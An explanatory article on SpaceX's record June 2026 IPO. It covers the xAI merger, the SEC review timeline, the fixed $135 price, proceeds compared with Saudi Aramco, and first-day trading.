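# The 2026 SpaceX IPO: Its Size, Valuation and Timing

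## SpaceX before the listing and how an American IPO works

Space Exploration Technologies Corp., known as SpaceX, is an American company that launches rockets, sells satellite internet access and develops artificial intelligence. Elon Musk founded it in 2002 and is its chief executive. For 24 years its shares belonged to Musk, employees and private investors. In June 2026 it held the largest initial public offering (IPO) ever. An IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the public, after which the shares trade on an exchange.

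A company that sells shares to the American public must publish a prospectus with its accounts, its risks and the terms of the sale. SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, the version of 3 June 2026, divides the business into three segments. The Space segment carries satellites, cargo and astronauts on Falcon rockets and is developing Starship, a much larger rocket that SpaceX intends to make fully reusable. Connectivity is mostly Starlink, a network of about 9,600 satellites with some 10.3 million internet subscribers at the end of March 2026. The AI segment makes the Grok models, runs the social network X and builds data centres.

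Together the three businesses had revenue of $18.7 billion and a net loss of $4.9 billion in 2025. These figures include the AI business, although SpaceX did not own it that year. Musk already controlled both companies, so SpaceX restated its past accounts as if they had always been one company, as it explained in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Rockets and Starlink alone brought in about $15.5 billion.

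### Why Musk kept the company private

For most of SpaceX's history, Musk tied any listing to Mars. On 6 June 2013 he wrote on Twitter that he had no near-term plans for an IPO and that one would be possible only when a Mars transport ship was flying regularly. The Next Web inferred that investors would be waiting a while. On 7 June Musk emailed his employees, some of whom had complained that they couldn't sell their shares on a stock market. GuruFocus, in *I am a better investor because I am a businessman*, reprinted the email from Ashlee Vance's biography of Musk.

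Musk wrote that SpaceX existed to create the technology for settling Mars, and that if public ownership made that less likely, the company should stay private until the transport system was in place. Most of the email, though, is about how stock markets treat engineering companies. Investors judge a public company by the quarter, and SpaceX had just had an awful one. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, would have targeted the company if it had been public. An engine had failed on the fourth flight of the Falcon 9, and a new version of the rocket was more than a year late. Musk expected each such setback to lower a public company's share price, and the swings to distract people from building things. He also disliked the reporting duties under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law on company accounts, and the class-action lawsuits that shareholders bring when a share price drops.

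Roughly twice a year, SpaceX gave employees a chance to turn their shares into cash. The company based the price on its estimate of what a stock market would pay in the absence of manias and panics. Musk wanted the price to rise steadily and never fall below that of the previous round. In mid-2013 he expected a price of $30 to $35 a share, which valued the company at $4 billion to $5 billion.

By May 2018 SpaceX was valued at $28 billion, and its policy on going public had not changed. "We can't go public until we're flying regularly to Mars," Gwynne Shotwell, the company's president, told CNBC that month, in an interview cited in The Space Review's *SpaceX, orbital data centers, and the journey to Mars*. Some people suggested listing Starlink separately, but that never happened.

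Musk's 2013 email left room for SpaceX to go public if it needed to raise a great deal of capital. In his view, that need had given Tesla and SolarCity, the solar-power company he chaired, no choice but to go public. By 2025, SpaceX had plans that required capital on that scale.

### What changed in December 2025

On 10 December 2025 Eric Berger, a space journalist at Ars Technica, posted an article on why he thought SpaceX would go public soon. Musk replied, "As usual, Eric is accurate," according to RNZ's *Elon Musk hints at possible SpaceX IPO in X post* (2025). His reply confirmed that SpaceX was moving toward an IPO but gave no date, size or price.

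Two days later SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, told shareholders in a memo that the company was preparing for a possible IPO in 2026. The Space Review quotes him as calling the timing, the valuation and whether it would happen at all "highly uncertain". The money would pay for a very high rate of Starship flights, AI data centres in space, a base on the Moon and missions to Mars, which had previously been the condition for a listing.

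The Bloomberg article *SpaceX sets $800 billion valuation, confirms 2026 IPO plans* (Grush and Ludlow, 2025) reported an early plan to raise significantly more than $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, but both figures turned out to be too low.

Andrew Chanin, whose firm ProcureAM manages a fund of space-company shares, was among those who suspected that the data centres were the reason for the change of mind. Demand for AI computing was outpacing the supply of electricity on the ground, and in the previous couple of months Musk had begun to promote satellites as the answer. They were guessing from the timing, but the prospectus fits the guess reasonably well, since SpaceX lists AI computing first among its uses for the proceeds, ahead of rockets and Starlink satellites. Until 2026 SpaceX had relied on venture capital, private funding rounds and customers such as NASA. A listing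 also allows a company to return to the public market for more money later, as Scientific American pointed out at the time of the debut.

Some of the objections of 2013 had lost force because SpaceX could write its own terms, though these don't protect the share price from a bad quarter. Its bylaws send certain shareholder claims to arbitration instead of the courts. The public bought Class A shares, which have one vote each, while Musk's Class B shares have ten votes each and let him control who sits on the board.

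### Private valuations and the merger with xAI

SpaceX's valuation more than quadrupled in the year before it listed. Grush and Ludlow report the first two valuations. In July 2025 the company set a price of $212 a share, which valued it at $400 billion. In December it let insiders sell shares at $421, which valued it at about $800 billion, and it overtook OpenAI as the world's most valuable private company.

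The third step came on 2 February 2026, when SpaceX bought xAI, the AI company Musk had started in 2023. The merger was a share swap that valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion. It also gave SpaceX the social network X, which xAI had bought in March 2025 for $33 billion in shares, according to Fortune (2026).

Accounts differ on how the $1.25 trillion divides between SpaceX and xAI. Some value xAI at $125 billion, which cannot be right if SpaceX was worth $1 trillion, because the total would then be $1.125 trillion. Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), citing people familiar with the deal, puts SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. The Reuters report in Profit's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026) gives the same figures. The $250 billion figure is also close to the roughly $230 billion at which investors valued xAI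 in an earlier funding round, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk Merges SpaceX and xAI in Deal Valued at $1.25 Trillion*.

Each xAI share became 0.1433 of a SpaceX share. SlashGear's *SpaceX Acquires xAI* values SpaceX at $526.59 a share and xAI at $75.46, and the exchange rate matches the ratio of these prices. At these values, xAI's owners received about a fifth of the combined company.

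SpaceX split each share into five on 4 May 2026, before the public paid $135 a share in the June IPO. Dividing the earlier prices by five makes them comparable with the IPO price.

| Date | Occasion | Price at the time | Price after the split | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Price set by SpaceX | $212 | $42.40 | $400 billion |
| December 2025 | Insider share sale | $421 | $84.20 | about $800 billion |
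| February 2026 | Merger with xAI | $526.59 | $105.32 | $1 trillion, or $1.25 trillion with xAI |
| June 2026 | IPO | $135 | $135 | about $1.77 trillion |

The last two columns show that from July 2025 to the IPO, the share price grew by a factor of about 3.2 and the company's value by a factor of about 4.4. The value grew more because SpaceX issued new shares, mainly to pay for xAI. Someone who held SpaceX stock throughout got the smaller gain. The IPO price was 28% higher than the share price at the merger four months earlier.

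The private figures show what insiders and private investors accepted, but they are not market prices, and they are weak evidence of what a large number of outside investors, free to sell at any time, would have paid. SpaceX set the price for its insider sales, and if it still followed its 2013 policy, it aimed for the price to rise steadily. In the merger, Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller, so the split between $1 trillion and $250 billion was not negotiated by independent parties.

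The merger also made the case for raising money much stronger. In the restated accounts, the three segments' capital expenditures totaled $20.7 billion in 2025, more than their combined revenue. The AI segment accounted for over 60% of that spending.

### The steps of an IPO

A company that wants to go public in the United States first hires underwriters, the banks that organise the sale, buy the shares from the company and sell them to investors for a fee. SpaceX had 23. They work with lawyers and auditors to draw up a registration statement on Form S-1, whose main part is the prospectus. The company may submit a draft confidentially to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. SpaceX did this in spring 2026, as CBS News reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceX files confidential initial public offering*. SEC staff comment on the draft and the company revises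 it before competitors and journalists can see the accounts.

SEC staff look for missing or misleading information. They do not judge whether the business is sound or the price is fair, and the cover of SpaceX's prospectus carries a notice that the SEC has neither approved nor disapproved of the shares.

Next the company files the S-1 publicly, often with details missing. SpaceX still left both the price and the number of shares blank in Amendment No. 1 on 1 June 2026. Anyone can read this preliminary prospectus, but the company may not sell shares until its registration takes effect.

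The roadshow comes next and lasts a week or two. Executives and underwriters present the company to investors, and the banks collect orders. Most companies announce a price range beforehand and use the orders to set the final price, which can fall inside or outside that range. SpaceX instead announced a single expected price before its roadshow began.

When the roadshow ends, the company and the banks set the IPO price and decide how many shares each investor gets. Trading normally starts the next day. Buyers and sellers on the exchange then set the price, and the first trade can be far from the IPO price. At the closing, usually a business day or so later, the underwriters pay the company and the company delivers the shares.

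### Basic terms, with an invented example

Suppose the founders and staff of a ferry company own 90 million shares. The company sells 10 million new shares to the public at $20 each and receives $200 million before fees.

Its *market capitalisation* is the share price multiplied by the number of shares outstanding, here $20 times 100 million, or $2 billion. The public has paid for only a tenth of that. The other $1.8 billion is the founders' and employees' stock, valued at the same price. If the shares jump to $25 on the first day, the market capitalisation becomes $2.5 billion, but the company still has only the $200 million it raised, and the gain goes to those who bought at $20.

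The *float* is the shares that the public can trade, excluding those that insiders hold or may not sell. Here it is 10 million shares, or 10% of the company. When the float is small, a modest amount of buying or selling can move the price a lot, and the market capitalisation of the whole company moves with it.

The founders and staff have probably signed a *lock-up*, an agreement that bars existing holders from selling for a set time after the IPO, often 180 days. When it ends, the supply of ferry shares could grow from 10 million to 100 million. Investors know the date in advance, and some sell before it.

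An *over-allotment option*, or greenshoe, gives the underwriters the right to buy extra shares from the company at the IPO price, usually for 30 days. If the option covers 1.5 million ferry shares, the banks typically sell 11.5 million shares to investors at the start, which leaves them 1.5 million short. If the price stays above $20, they use the option, and the company collects another $30 million. If the price falls below $20, they buy the missing shares on the exchange instead, which slows the fall.

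The *price-to-sales ratio* is market capitalisation divided by a year's revenue. If the ferries take in $100 million a year, the ratio is 20 at the IPO price. Investors more often divide market capitalisation by profit, but that ratio is no use when a company makes a loss, as SpaceX did in 2025.

SpaceX went public in June 2026, selling shares at $135 each, which gave it a market capitalisation of about $1.77 trillion. The shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 12 June, and the sale closed on 15 June. The underwriters used their over-allotment option in full, bringing the total to 638,888,888 shares and about $86 billion, according to *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026).

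## From confidential draft to first trade

SpaceX submitted its draft prospectus on 30 March 2026, and its shares began trading 74 days later, on 12 June. The draft was confidential for the first 51 of those days, and the figures and dates in the press came from anonymous sources.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since the draft |
|---|---|---|
| 30 March | First confidential draft | 0 |
| 24 April | First letter of comments from SEC staff | 25 |
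| 4 May | Five-for-one share split | 35 |
| 7 May | Second confidential draft | 38 |
| 20 May | Public S-1 | 51 |
| 1 June | First amendment, still without a price | 63 |
| 3 June | Second amendment, with the terms | 65 |
| 4 June | Start of the roadshow | 66 |
| 11 June | Pricing | 73 |
| 12 June | First trade on Nasdaq | 74 |
| 15 June | Closing | 77 |

### The first draft and its date

Congress created the confidential procedure for smaller companies in 2012, and SEC staff opened it to companies of every size in 2017. A company that files confidentially and later drops its IPO doesn't have to show its accounts to competitors. As the main condition, the SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* (2017) requires a company to publish its S-1 and all earlier drafts at least 15 days before any roadshow.

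SpaceX submitted its confidential draft on 30 March 2026, according to the cover of its *Confidential Draft Submission No. 1* (2026), which is available on a mirror of EDGAR, the SEC's filing database. *Post-mortem* (2026), a study of the SEC's letters to SpaceX by the accounting writers Usvyatsky and McKenna, uses the same date. Most accounts date the submission to April. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) gives 1 April, two days late, as does a letter to the company from Levine, DiNapoli and Frost (2026), who run or oversee three large public pension funds.

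News of SpaceX's confidential filing broke on 1 April, when Bloomberg published a story at 3:48 p.m. UTC that appears on Bloomberg Law as *SpaceX Said to File Confidentially for IPO Before AI Rivals* (2026). The story didn't give the filing date, and later writers probably mistook the date of the story for the date of the filing.

The draft already contained the plan for two classes of shares and the accounts restated to include xAI. It left the price range, number of shares, exchange, ticker symbol and bank names blank, and mentioned a coming share split without giving the ratio. Some of these blanks were a formality. SpaceX had already lined up its five lead banks, but SEC staff have let companies leave the underwriters out of a first draft since March 2025, according to Goodwin's *The SEC staff enhances draft registration statement accommodations* (2025). The draft also contained no valuation,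 so none could have leaked from it.

### What SEC staff wanted changed

SEC staff sent their first letter on 24 April, with 56 comments. Usvyatsky and McKenna compare this with 50 recent IPOs studied by the accounting firm Deloitte, where the average was 22 and the highest 45. But large and complicated companies have drawn about as many or more. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase got 55 in 2020, and the Chinese internet company Alibaba got 86 in 2014. The correspondence with SpaceX went through four rounds, which is normal.

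SEC staff asked more than once why SpaceX did not report monthly active users, a standard measure for a social network. By June the company was advertising about 550 million across Grok and X. Other comments led to changes in the sections on risks, taxes and the useful lives of equipment. Useful life matters because SpaceX spends billions on AI chips, and spreading their cost over more years reduces the loss it reports each year. The public version also included more on the limits to shareholders' right to sue, according to National Law Review's *SpaceX IPO About to Launch Into Orbit* (2026), which compared it with the March draft before the SEC released its letters.

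In its opening pages, the March draft credits its market data to 35 organisations, giving only their names. SpaceX's *Confidential Draft Submission No. 2* (2026), of 7 May, instead lists 41 reports and web pages, nearly all with titles and dates, and states that SpaceX commissioned none of them.

The SEC reviewed SpaceX's filing at close to its usual pace. The first letter took 25 days, and advisers to companies expect it within 30. The 74 days from draft to trading were close to the 75 to 80 that National Law Review gives as the historical norm. People familiar with the plans thought the review was unusually quick, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX accelerates IPO timeline, targets June 12 listing on Nasdaq, sources say* (2026), but it looks fast mainly in comparison with the previous autumn's backlog. When the government reopened in November 2025 after a record shutdown, first comments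 were taking about 70 days, according to *Corp Fin's Disclosure Review Program* (2026), so anyone who drew up a timetable that winter had reason to allow for delay.

Outsiders tried to influence the review without having seen the draft. According to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Financials Flagged as Concern to SEC by Advocacy Group* (2026), SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, asked the SEC on 6 May to check SpaceX's accounts, its auditor's independence and its dealings with Musk's other companies. Levine and colleagues relied on press reports in objecting to Musk's powers over the company. Both letters came before the public filing. A drawback of the confidential procedure is that critics have to argue from leaks while the staff are still asking for changes.

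### The share split and the choice of Nasdaq

Without the five-for-one split of 4 May, the IPO price would have been $675 a share instead of $135, a high price for a small investor who wants to buy whole shares.

The second draft, three days later, restated all the per-share figures to match. It also filled in the exchange (Nasdaq), the ticker symbol (SPCX) and the lead banks (Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Citigroup and JPMorgan). The price and the number of shares were still missing.

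Reuters had reported in March that SpaceX was leaning towards Nasdaq over the New York Stock Exchange because it wanted early entry to the Nasdaq-100 index, for which Nasdaq had just introduced a faster route. SpaceX took the ticker SPCX, which an investment fund run by Tuttle Capital Management had used until April. When the fund switched to SPCK, people immediately guessed that SpaceX would take the free symbol. On 1 June, SpaceX, a Texas corporation with its head office at Starbase, added a second listing on Nasdaq Texas.

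### The public filing and the 15-day wait

SpaceX filed its S-1 publicly on 20 May, without a share price. The filing showed that the company had lost $4.28 billion on revenue of $4.69 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Filing Reveals $4.28 Billion Loss, Musk’s Tight Grip* (2026).

The roadshow began on 4 June, exactly 15 days after SpaceX made its filing public, which is the minimum gap that SEC staff allow. SpaceX had planned this timing, as Reuters reported both dates on 15 May, before either event.

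The wait is meant to give investors time to study a prospectus before the selling starts. SEC staff kept it for IPOs when they loosened other parts of the procedure in 2025, according to the law firm Fried Frank (2025). In May 2026, members of a committee that advises the SEC on small companies suggested shortening or abolishing the wait so that these companies can sell shares while markets are good, according to Orrick's *Making IPOs Great Again* (2026).

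The 15 days helped the public less than they might seem to. Big investors had a head start, as *SpaceX has filed confidentially for IPO ahead of AI rivals* (Lipschultz and Ludlow, 2026) reported that the company had told them to expect briefings from its executives in April. SEC rules allow such "testing-the-waters" meetings with institutions before the prospectus is public. For most of the wait, the public could read the accounts but not the terms. The amendment of 1 June named all 23 banks but left the price range blank, as the March draft had. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave the terms on 3 June. The company would offer 555,555,555 shares at a single expected price of $135, with an over-allotment option on 83,333,333 more. Ordinary investors could read the accounts for 22 days before the pricing, but they had an expected price for only the last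 eight.

### From the roadshow to the closing

On 4 June SpaceX opened a website for the offering with a recorded presentation, a factsheet and case studies of customers such as United Airlines. It also posted what it called a "hype video" on X. American law treats such sales material as part of the offer, so the company had to file it with the SEC, including screenshots of the site, as SpaceX's *Free Writing Prospectus* (2026). The site scheduled the final price for 11 June and the start of trading for 12 June, when individual investors would also learn whether they would get any shares.

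SpaceX was also selling shares in other countries at the same time. Its *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Launch of Initial Public Offering* (2026) refers to filings in Canada, Australia and Japan, and to a prospectus filed with the German regulator for small investors in seven European countries and Switzerland. SpaceX's *EU Prospectus Summary* (2026), dated 5 June, said the company could enlarge the American offering until the registration took effect, but it did not do so.

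The SEC decides when that last legal step, making the registration effective, happens. By law, a registration takes effect automatically 20 days after its latest amendment. Companies put a standard sentence on the cover to prevent this, and when they are ready to sell, they ask the SEC to declare the registration effective at a time they choose, which lawyers call acceleration. In a letter of 9 June, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, to delay this step for SpaceX. She argued that retirement savers could lose money if the valuation did not hold up, and that they would have little recourse against misconduct.

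The SEC declared the registration effective, apparently on 11 June. Insiders of a newly registered company must report their holdings by the day the registration takes effect, and one such report, listed as SEC's *Form 3* (2026), has that date. The SEC also waits at least 20 business days after a registration takes effect before it publishes its comment letters, and it published SpaceX's on 13 July, the 20th business day after 11 June. Buyers in the IPO therefore could not read the staff's questions before they bought.

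SpaceX and its banks set the price at the previously announced $135 a share on the evening of Thursday 11 June. The sale came to $75 billion, according to Law360's *Gibson Dunn, Davis Polk Launch SpaceX's Record $75B IPO*. Trading began on Nasdaq the next day, and *Astronaut costumes, teenage crypto millionaires, and a $300 million bet* (Roytburg, 2026) describes people in astronaut costumes outside. The sale closed on Monday 15 June.

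### How accurate the early reports were

Every figure for the offering's size or value before 3 June came from unnamed sources. SpaceX had a legal reason to keep quiet, because the SEC's "gun-jumping" rules bar a company from stirring up demand before investors can read its prospectus. The SEC has questioned Google and Groupon over interviews and leaked memos. Leaks can have the same effect as publicity, whoever is behind them. National Law Review makes this point about SpaceX, whose plans the financial weekly Barron's called an "open secret".

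The table compares the main reports with the outcome. SpaceX raised $75 billion before the over-allotment option, at a valuation of about $1.77 trillion, and its shares first traded on 12 June. The January report is a Financial Times article that The Irish Times reprinted as *SpaceX weighs June IPO timed to planetary alignment and Elon Musk’s birthday* (2026).

| Published | Source | Sum to raise | Valuation | Listing | Result |
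|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Grush and Ludlow | well over $30 billion | about $1.5 trillion | 2026 | Sum far too low, valuation 15% too low |
| 28 January | The Irish Times | up to $50 billion | about $1.5 trillion | mid-June | Sum a third too low, valuation 15% too low, date right |
| 1 April | Lipschultz and Ludlow | up to $75 billion | over $1.75 trillion | June | All right |
| 6 May | Bloomberg Law | none given | over $2 trillion | none given | Valuation at least 13% too high |
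| 15 May | Reuters | about $75 billion | about $1.75 trillion | 12 June | All right |
| 20 May | Bloomberg Law | up to $75 billion | over $2 trillion | none given | Sum right, valuation at least 13% too high |
| 20 May | Axios | none given | none given | late June | About two weeks late |

The reports did not become steadily more accurate as the IPO approached. Bloomberg reported the correct valuation in April but an incorrect one in May, two weeks before the terms came out. In the same week, Reuters and Bloomberg, both relying on people close to the deal, reported valuations at least $250 billion apart.

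The amount to be raised varied less than the valuation and did not change from April onwards, since a company can decide how much money it wants, while its valuation depends on what investors will pay. The $2 trillion figure may still have accurately described what SpaceX hoped for in May, before the company settled for less.

Reuters was by far the most accurate on dates. Its 15 May story correctly gave the dates of the public filing, the start of the roadshow, the share sale and the listing. Whoever talked to Reuters evidently knew the working timetable. The story also had the correct exchange and ticker, which SpaceX had included in its second draft eight days earlier. Its only error was to report 21 banks, when the final list had 23.

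### Why June

SpaceX's need for money, above all for AI computing, is well documented. Its loss for the first quarter of 2026 was nearly as large as its loss for all of 2025. The people who spoke to the Financial Times in January also cited the cost of developing Starship and Musk's belief that he needs data centres in orbit to compete with Google and OpenAI. All this explains why the company wanted a very large sum soon, but it would have explained a listing in April or September equally well.

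The need to refinance debt may also have led SpaceX to hurry. But none of the three fullest reports from inside sources, published in January, on 1 April and on 15 May, mentions it, so any link between the debt and the June timing is a guess.

SpaceX may also have wanted to go public before OpenAI and Anthropic. Lipschultz and Ludlow pointed out that a June listing would make it the first of three possible giant IPOs, but they did not report that anyone at SpaceX chose the date for this reason. The motive is plausible because all three companies would be asking many of the same funds for tens of billions of dollars, and those funds would have the most to spend when the first company asked.

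Five people told the Financial Times that Musk had proposed timing the IPO to a conjunction of Jupiter and Venus, which would appear about one degree apart on 8 and 9 June, and to his birthday on 28 June. These are the only reasons that anyone with inside knowledge gave for choosing June in particular. The five people described it as a real target, although Musk likes to joke about business decisions. Some bankers and investors took it seriously and complained that June was too soon, because SpaceX had not yet filed anything and they worried about how President Trump's tariff threats would affect the market.

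Neither the planetary conjunction nor Musk's birthday can have determined the final date. The conjunction was over by 12 June, and the birthday, 28 June, was a Sunday, when American exchanges are closed. According to Reuters, by May SpaceX was targeting late June, around the birthday, but it brought the date forward by about two weeks, partly because the SEC's review had gone faster than expected. This suggests that the birthday was not the company's main concern.

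After SpaceX filed publicly on 20 May, the 15-day rule prevented it from starting its roadshow before 4 June. The company spent a week presenting to investors and collecting orders, set the price on the following Thursday, and began trading on the Friday. The IPO may well have been in June because Musk wanted it then, but the SEC's review and the 15-day rule largely determined the exact day.

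## How much was raised, at what price and from whom

SpaceX sold 638,888,888 new shares at $135 each, for a total of $86.25 billion. The main offering was 555,555,555 shares, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). That is $75 billion divided by $135, rounded down to a whole share, which left the proceeds $75 short of $75 billion. SpaceX evidently set the sum and the price first, then calculated the number of shares.

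The other 83,333,333 shares came from the over-allotment option and brought in $11.25 billion. With the shares trading well above $135, the banks used the option in full by the closing on 15 June, the second day of trading. Using it so early had a drawback for later buyers, because the banks no longer needed to buy shares on the exchange if the price fell, unless they had sold more than the option covered.

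### Gross and net proceeds

Gross proceeds are what investors pay, and net proceeds are what the company keeps after the banks' fee and its own costs, such as legal, audit and filing fees. SpaceX estimated its own costs at $55 million.

| | Main offering only | With the extra shares |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 555,555,555 | 638,888,888 |
| Gross proceeds | $75.00 billion | $86.25 billion |
| Banks' fee | $0.50 billion | $0.50 billion |
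| Other costs | $0.055 billion | $0.055 billion |
| Net proceeds | $74.4 billion | $85.7 billion |

The fee is the same in both columns because the banks agreed to take nothing on the extra shares.

In its closing announcement, SpaceX gave its *gross* proceeds as $85.7 billion. That is too low, since 638,888,888 shares at $135 each come to $86.25 billion. $85.7 billion is the net figure in both the prospectus of 3 June and the second-quarter results that SpaceX (2026) published in August, so SpaceX probably mislabelled it in the June press release. The difference is only about $555 million, but it matters when comparing SpaceX with other IPOs, because their published totals are nearly always gross.

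### The comparison with Saudi Aramco

The previous record belonged to Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, which listed in Riyadh in December 2019. The Saudi government sold 3 billion shares at 32 riyals ($8.53) each, for a total of $25.6 billion, according to Latham & Watkins (2019), a law firm that advised the banks. In January 2020 the banks exercised an option on another 450 million shares, which brought the total to $29.4 billion, as Saadi (2020) reported for S&P Global.

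Press comparisons often mix totals that include the extra shares with totals that don't. Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Raises $75 Billion in Biggest Debut of All Time* (2026) reports "more than double" by comparing SpaceX's $75 billion, which excludes the extra shares, to Aramco's $29.4 billion, which includes them. On a like-for-like basis, SpaceX raised nearly three times as much as Aramco.

| | SpaceX, 2026 | Saudi Aramco, 2019 | Ratio |
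|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra shares | $75.0 billion | $25.6 billion | 2.9 |
| With the extra shares | $86.25 billion | $29.4 billion | 2.9 |
| Before the extra shares, adjusted for inflation | $75.0 billion | $33.2 billion | 2.3 |
| Part of the company sold, before the extra shares | 4.2% | 1.5% | |
| Seller | the company | the Saudi government | |

The first two ratios match because both options were for 15% of the main offering. The inflation-adjusted figure is from a Reuters report in The Daily Record, *Musk’s SpaceX prices record $75B IPO at $135 a share* (2026), and implies that prices rose by about 30% in six and a half years. SpaceX holds the record for money raised by a wide margin, but Aramco was more valuable at its IPO in real terms. The same adjustment raises Aramco's valuation from $1.71 trillion to $2.21 trillion, compared with $1.77 trillion for SpaceX.

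The two IPOs also differed in who received the money. Aramco sold no new shares, so its IPO brought the company no cash. Saudi Aramco's *Frequently asked questions* states that investors were buying from the government. The Los Angeles Times' *Saudi Aramco raises $25.6 billion in world's biggest IPO* (2019) reports that the government passed the proceeds to the Public Investment Fund, the state's investment arm. SpaceX issued every share in its offering and received all the proceeds, while Musk and the other existing owners sold nothing.

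By SpaceX's count, everyone who acquired its shares before the IPO paid a combined $81.1 billion, an average of $6.48 a share. IPO buyers paid more than that total for 4.9% of the company.

### A single price instead of a range

In an ordinary IPO with a price range, each fund tells the banks during the roadshow how many shares it would take and, often, up to what price. A fund might want a million shares at the bottom of the range but only half as many at the top. The banks add up these orders in a book, which shows roughly how many shares they could sell at each price. If there are enough orders at the top of the range to cover all the shares on offer, the company can charge the top price or raise the range. Aramco set a range of 30 to 32 riyals and sold its shares at 32.

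SpaceX published a single price of $135 a share, and the Miami Herald summed up the company's message to Wall Street as take it or walk away. Rick Meckler of the investment firm Cherry Lane told Reuters that he had never seen a company announce its price instead of setting it based on investors' orders.

According to the prospectus, SpaceX negotiated the price with the five lead banks, which considered market conditions, SpaceX's results and prospects, and the valuations of similar companies. The banks probably also had a fair idea of what large funds would pay, since SpaceX had planned private briefings for those funds in April. The fixed price removed the public part of the bargaining, in which investors can push a price up or down after reading the prospectus.

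Legally, $135 was only an expected price until 11 June. In its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors*, the document for small investors in Europe, SpaceX set a maximum price of $162, 20% higher, and warned that anyone who bid less than $135 should not expect any shares. SpaceX could therefore have charged more, and the banks had orders for several times the number of shares on sale, but the company kept the price at $135.

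A fixed price is easy for individual investors to understand because they know what they will pay when they place an order. It also spares the company the bad publicity of cutting its price range, though weak demand at $135 would have been just as embarrassing. The drawback is that the orders showed SpaceX how many shares investors wanted at $135, but not how many they would have bought at $150.

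SpaceX confirmed the price, which was already known, just after 3 p.m. in New York on 11 June, while the stock market was still open. According to The Daily Record, companies usually wait until the market closes at 4 p.m., because news that moves the market before then could disrupt the sale.

### How many shares investors ordered

Reports of total demand differ widely. Gioino (2026), in *Live updates from SpaceX IPO debut*, puts it at more than $250 billion, while the highest press reports put it above $350 billion. Those figures are 2.9 and 4.1 times the full $86.25 billion of shares on sale. Gioino also describes the offering as close to four times oversubscribed, which fits the higher total better.

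Orders overstate how much investors wanted to buy. An investor who expects to get a quarter of an order has good reason to ask for four times the shares they want, and SpaceX's fixed price made this safer because no order could push the price up. The totals are good evidence that SpaceX could have sold all its shares for somewhat more than $135, but they don't reliably show that investors had $250 billion, let alone $350 billion, ready to spend on SpaceX.

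### The first day of trading

The shares opened at $150 shortly before noon on 12 June, 11% above the IPO price. They reached about $175 in the early afternoon and closed at about $161, up 19%. Reports of the exact close range from $160.95 to Gioino's $161.11. More than 500 million shares changed hands, worth about $80 billion, according to The Nightly's *Shares in Elon Musk’s SpaceX gain almost 20 per cent*. That volume equals more than three quarters of the shares in the offering, although traders may have bought and sold the same shares many times.

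Finance researchers call the first-day gain on the shares sold "money left on the table". It is the closing price minus the IPO price, times the number of shares sold. Using a closing price of $160.95, the gain was $25.95 a share.

- On the 555,555,555 shares in the main offering, it comes to $14.4 billion.
- On all 638,888,888 shares, it comes to $16.6 billion.

Even the smaller sum is more than half of what Aramco raised in its main offering and nearly 29 times what SpaceX paid its banks.

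### Was $135 too low?

The shares were arguably priced too low. The banks had far more orders than shares, SpaceX had room to raise the price, and on the first day investors paid at least 11% more than the offer price for hundreds of millions of shares. Banks also have reason to prefer a low price, which makes an offering easier to sell and pleases the funds that get shares, which are their regular customers. A company normally resists by pointing to strong demand from investors, but SpaceX gave up that argument by announcing the price before taking orders.

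However, a rise of 19% is not unusual. Matt Kennedy of Renaissance Capital, an IPO research firm, told Reuters before trading began that most IPOs rise by 10% to 15% and that less than 10% would be a bit disappointing. He would have seen a rise of more than 50% as a sign of pure hype. By that standard, SpaceX gave up only slightly more than usual in percentage terms, and the dollar amount is enormous because the offering was so large.

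The calculation also assumes that SpaceX could have sold all 639 million shares at the closing price, which is doubtful. That price comes from the day's last few trades, among people who badly want to buy or sell at that moment. Finding buyers for so many shares at once is harder, and the seller would normally have to accept less. At the opening price of $150, the gain on all the shares would have been $9.6 billion instead of $16.6 billion.

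The cost to SpaceX's existing owners was small. At $160.95 a share, the company could have raised the same $86.25 billion by issuing about 103 million fewer shares, or 0.8% of all its stock. Musk and the other existing owners gave up that much of the company in return for a sale that was nearly certain to succeed and a first day of trading that pleased the new shareholders. A company that expects to need a lot more capital might reasonably accept that trade.

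A first-day price doesn't show what a company is worth. Aramco rose 10% on its first day and was below its IPO price within months. Facebook lost nearly half its value in the three months after its 2012 IPO and spent more than a year below its IPO price, but then became one of the best performers among very large IPOs, according to Gioino. Most newly listed companies do worse than the market over their first three years, according to research by Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, cited in Axios' *SpaceX shoots 19% higher in first day of trading*. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that by early August SpaceX's shares had fallen 16% since their first close, which would put them back near $135.

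SpaceX could very probably have sold its shares for more than $135 on 11 June, perhaps $145 or $150, so in that narrow sense it underpriced them. But the first-day rise is weak evidence that the business was worth more than $135 a share.

### Who got the shares

SpaceX planned to set aside 30% of the shares for individual investors, about three times the usual amount for an offering of this size, according to Gioino. The Daily Record still gave 30% when it reported the price on 11 June. A day later The Nightly, also drawing on Reuters, reported that individuals had received about 20%. That is about $15 billion of the main offering, instead of the planned $22.5 billion.

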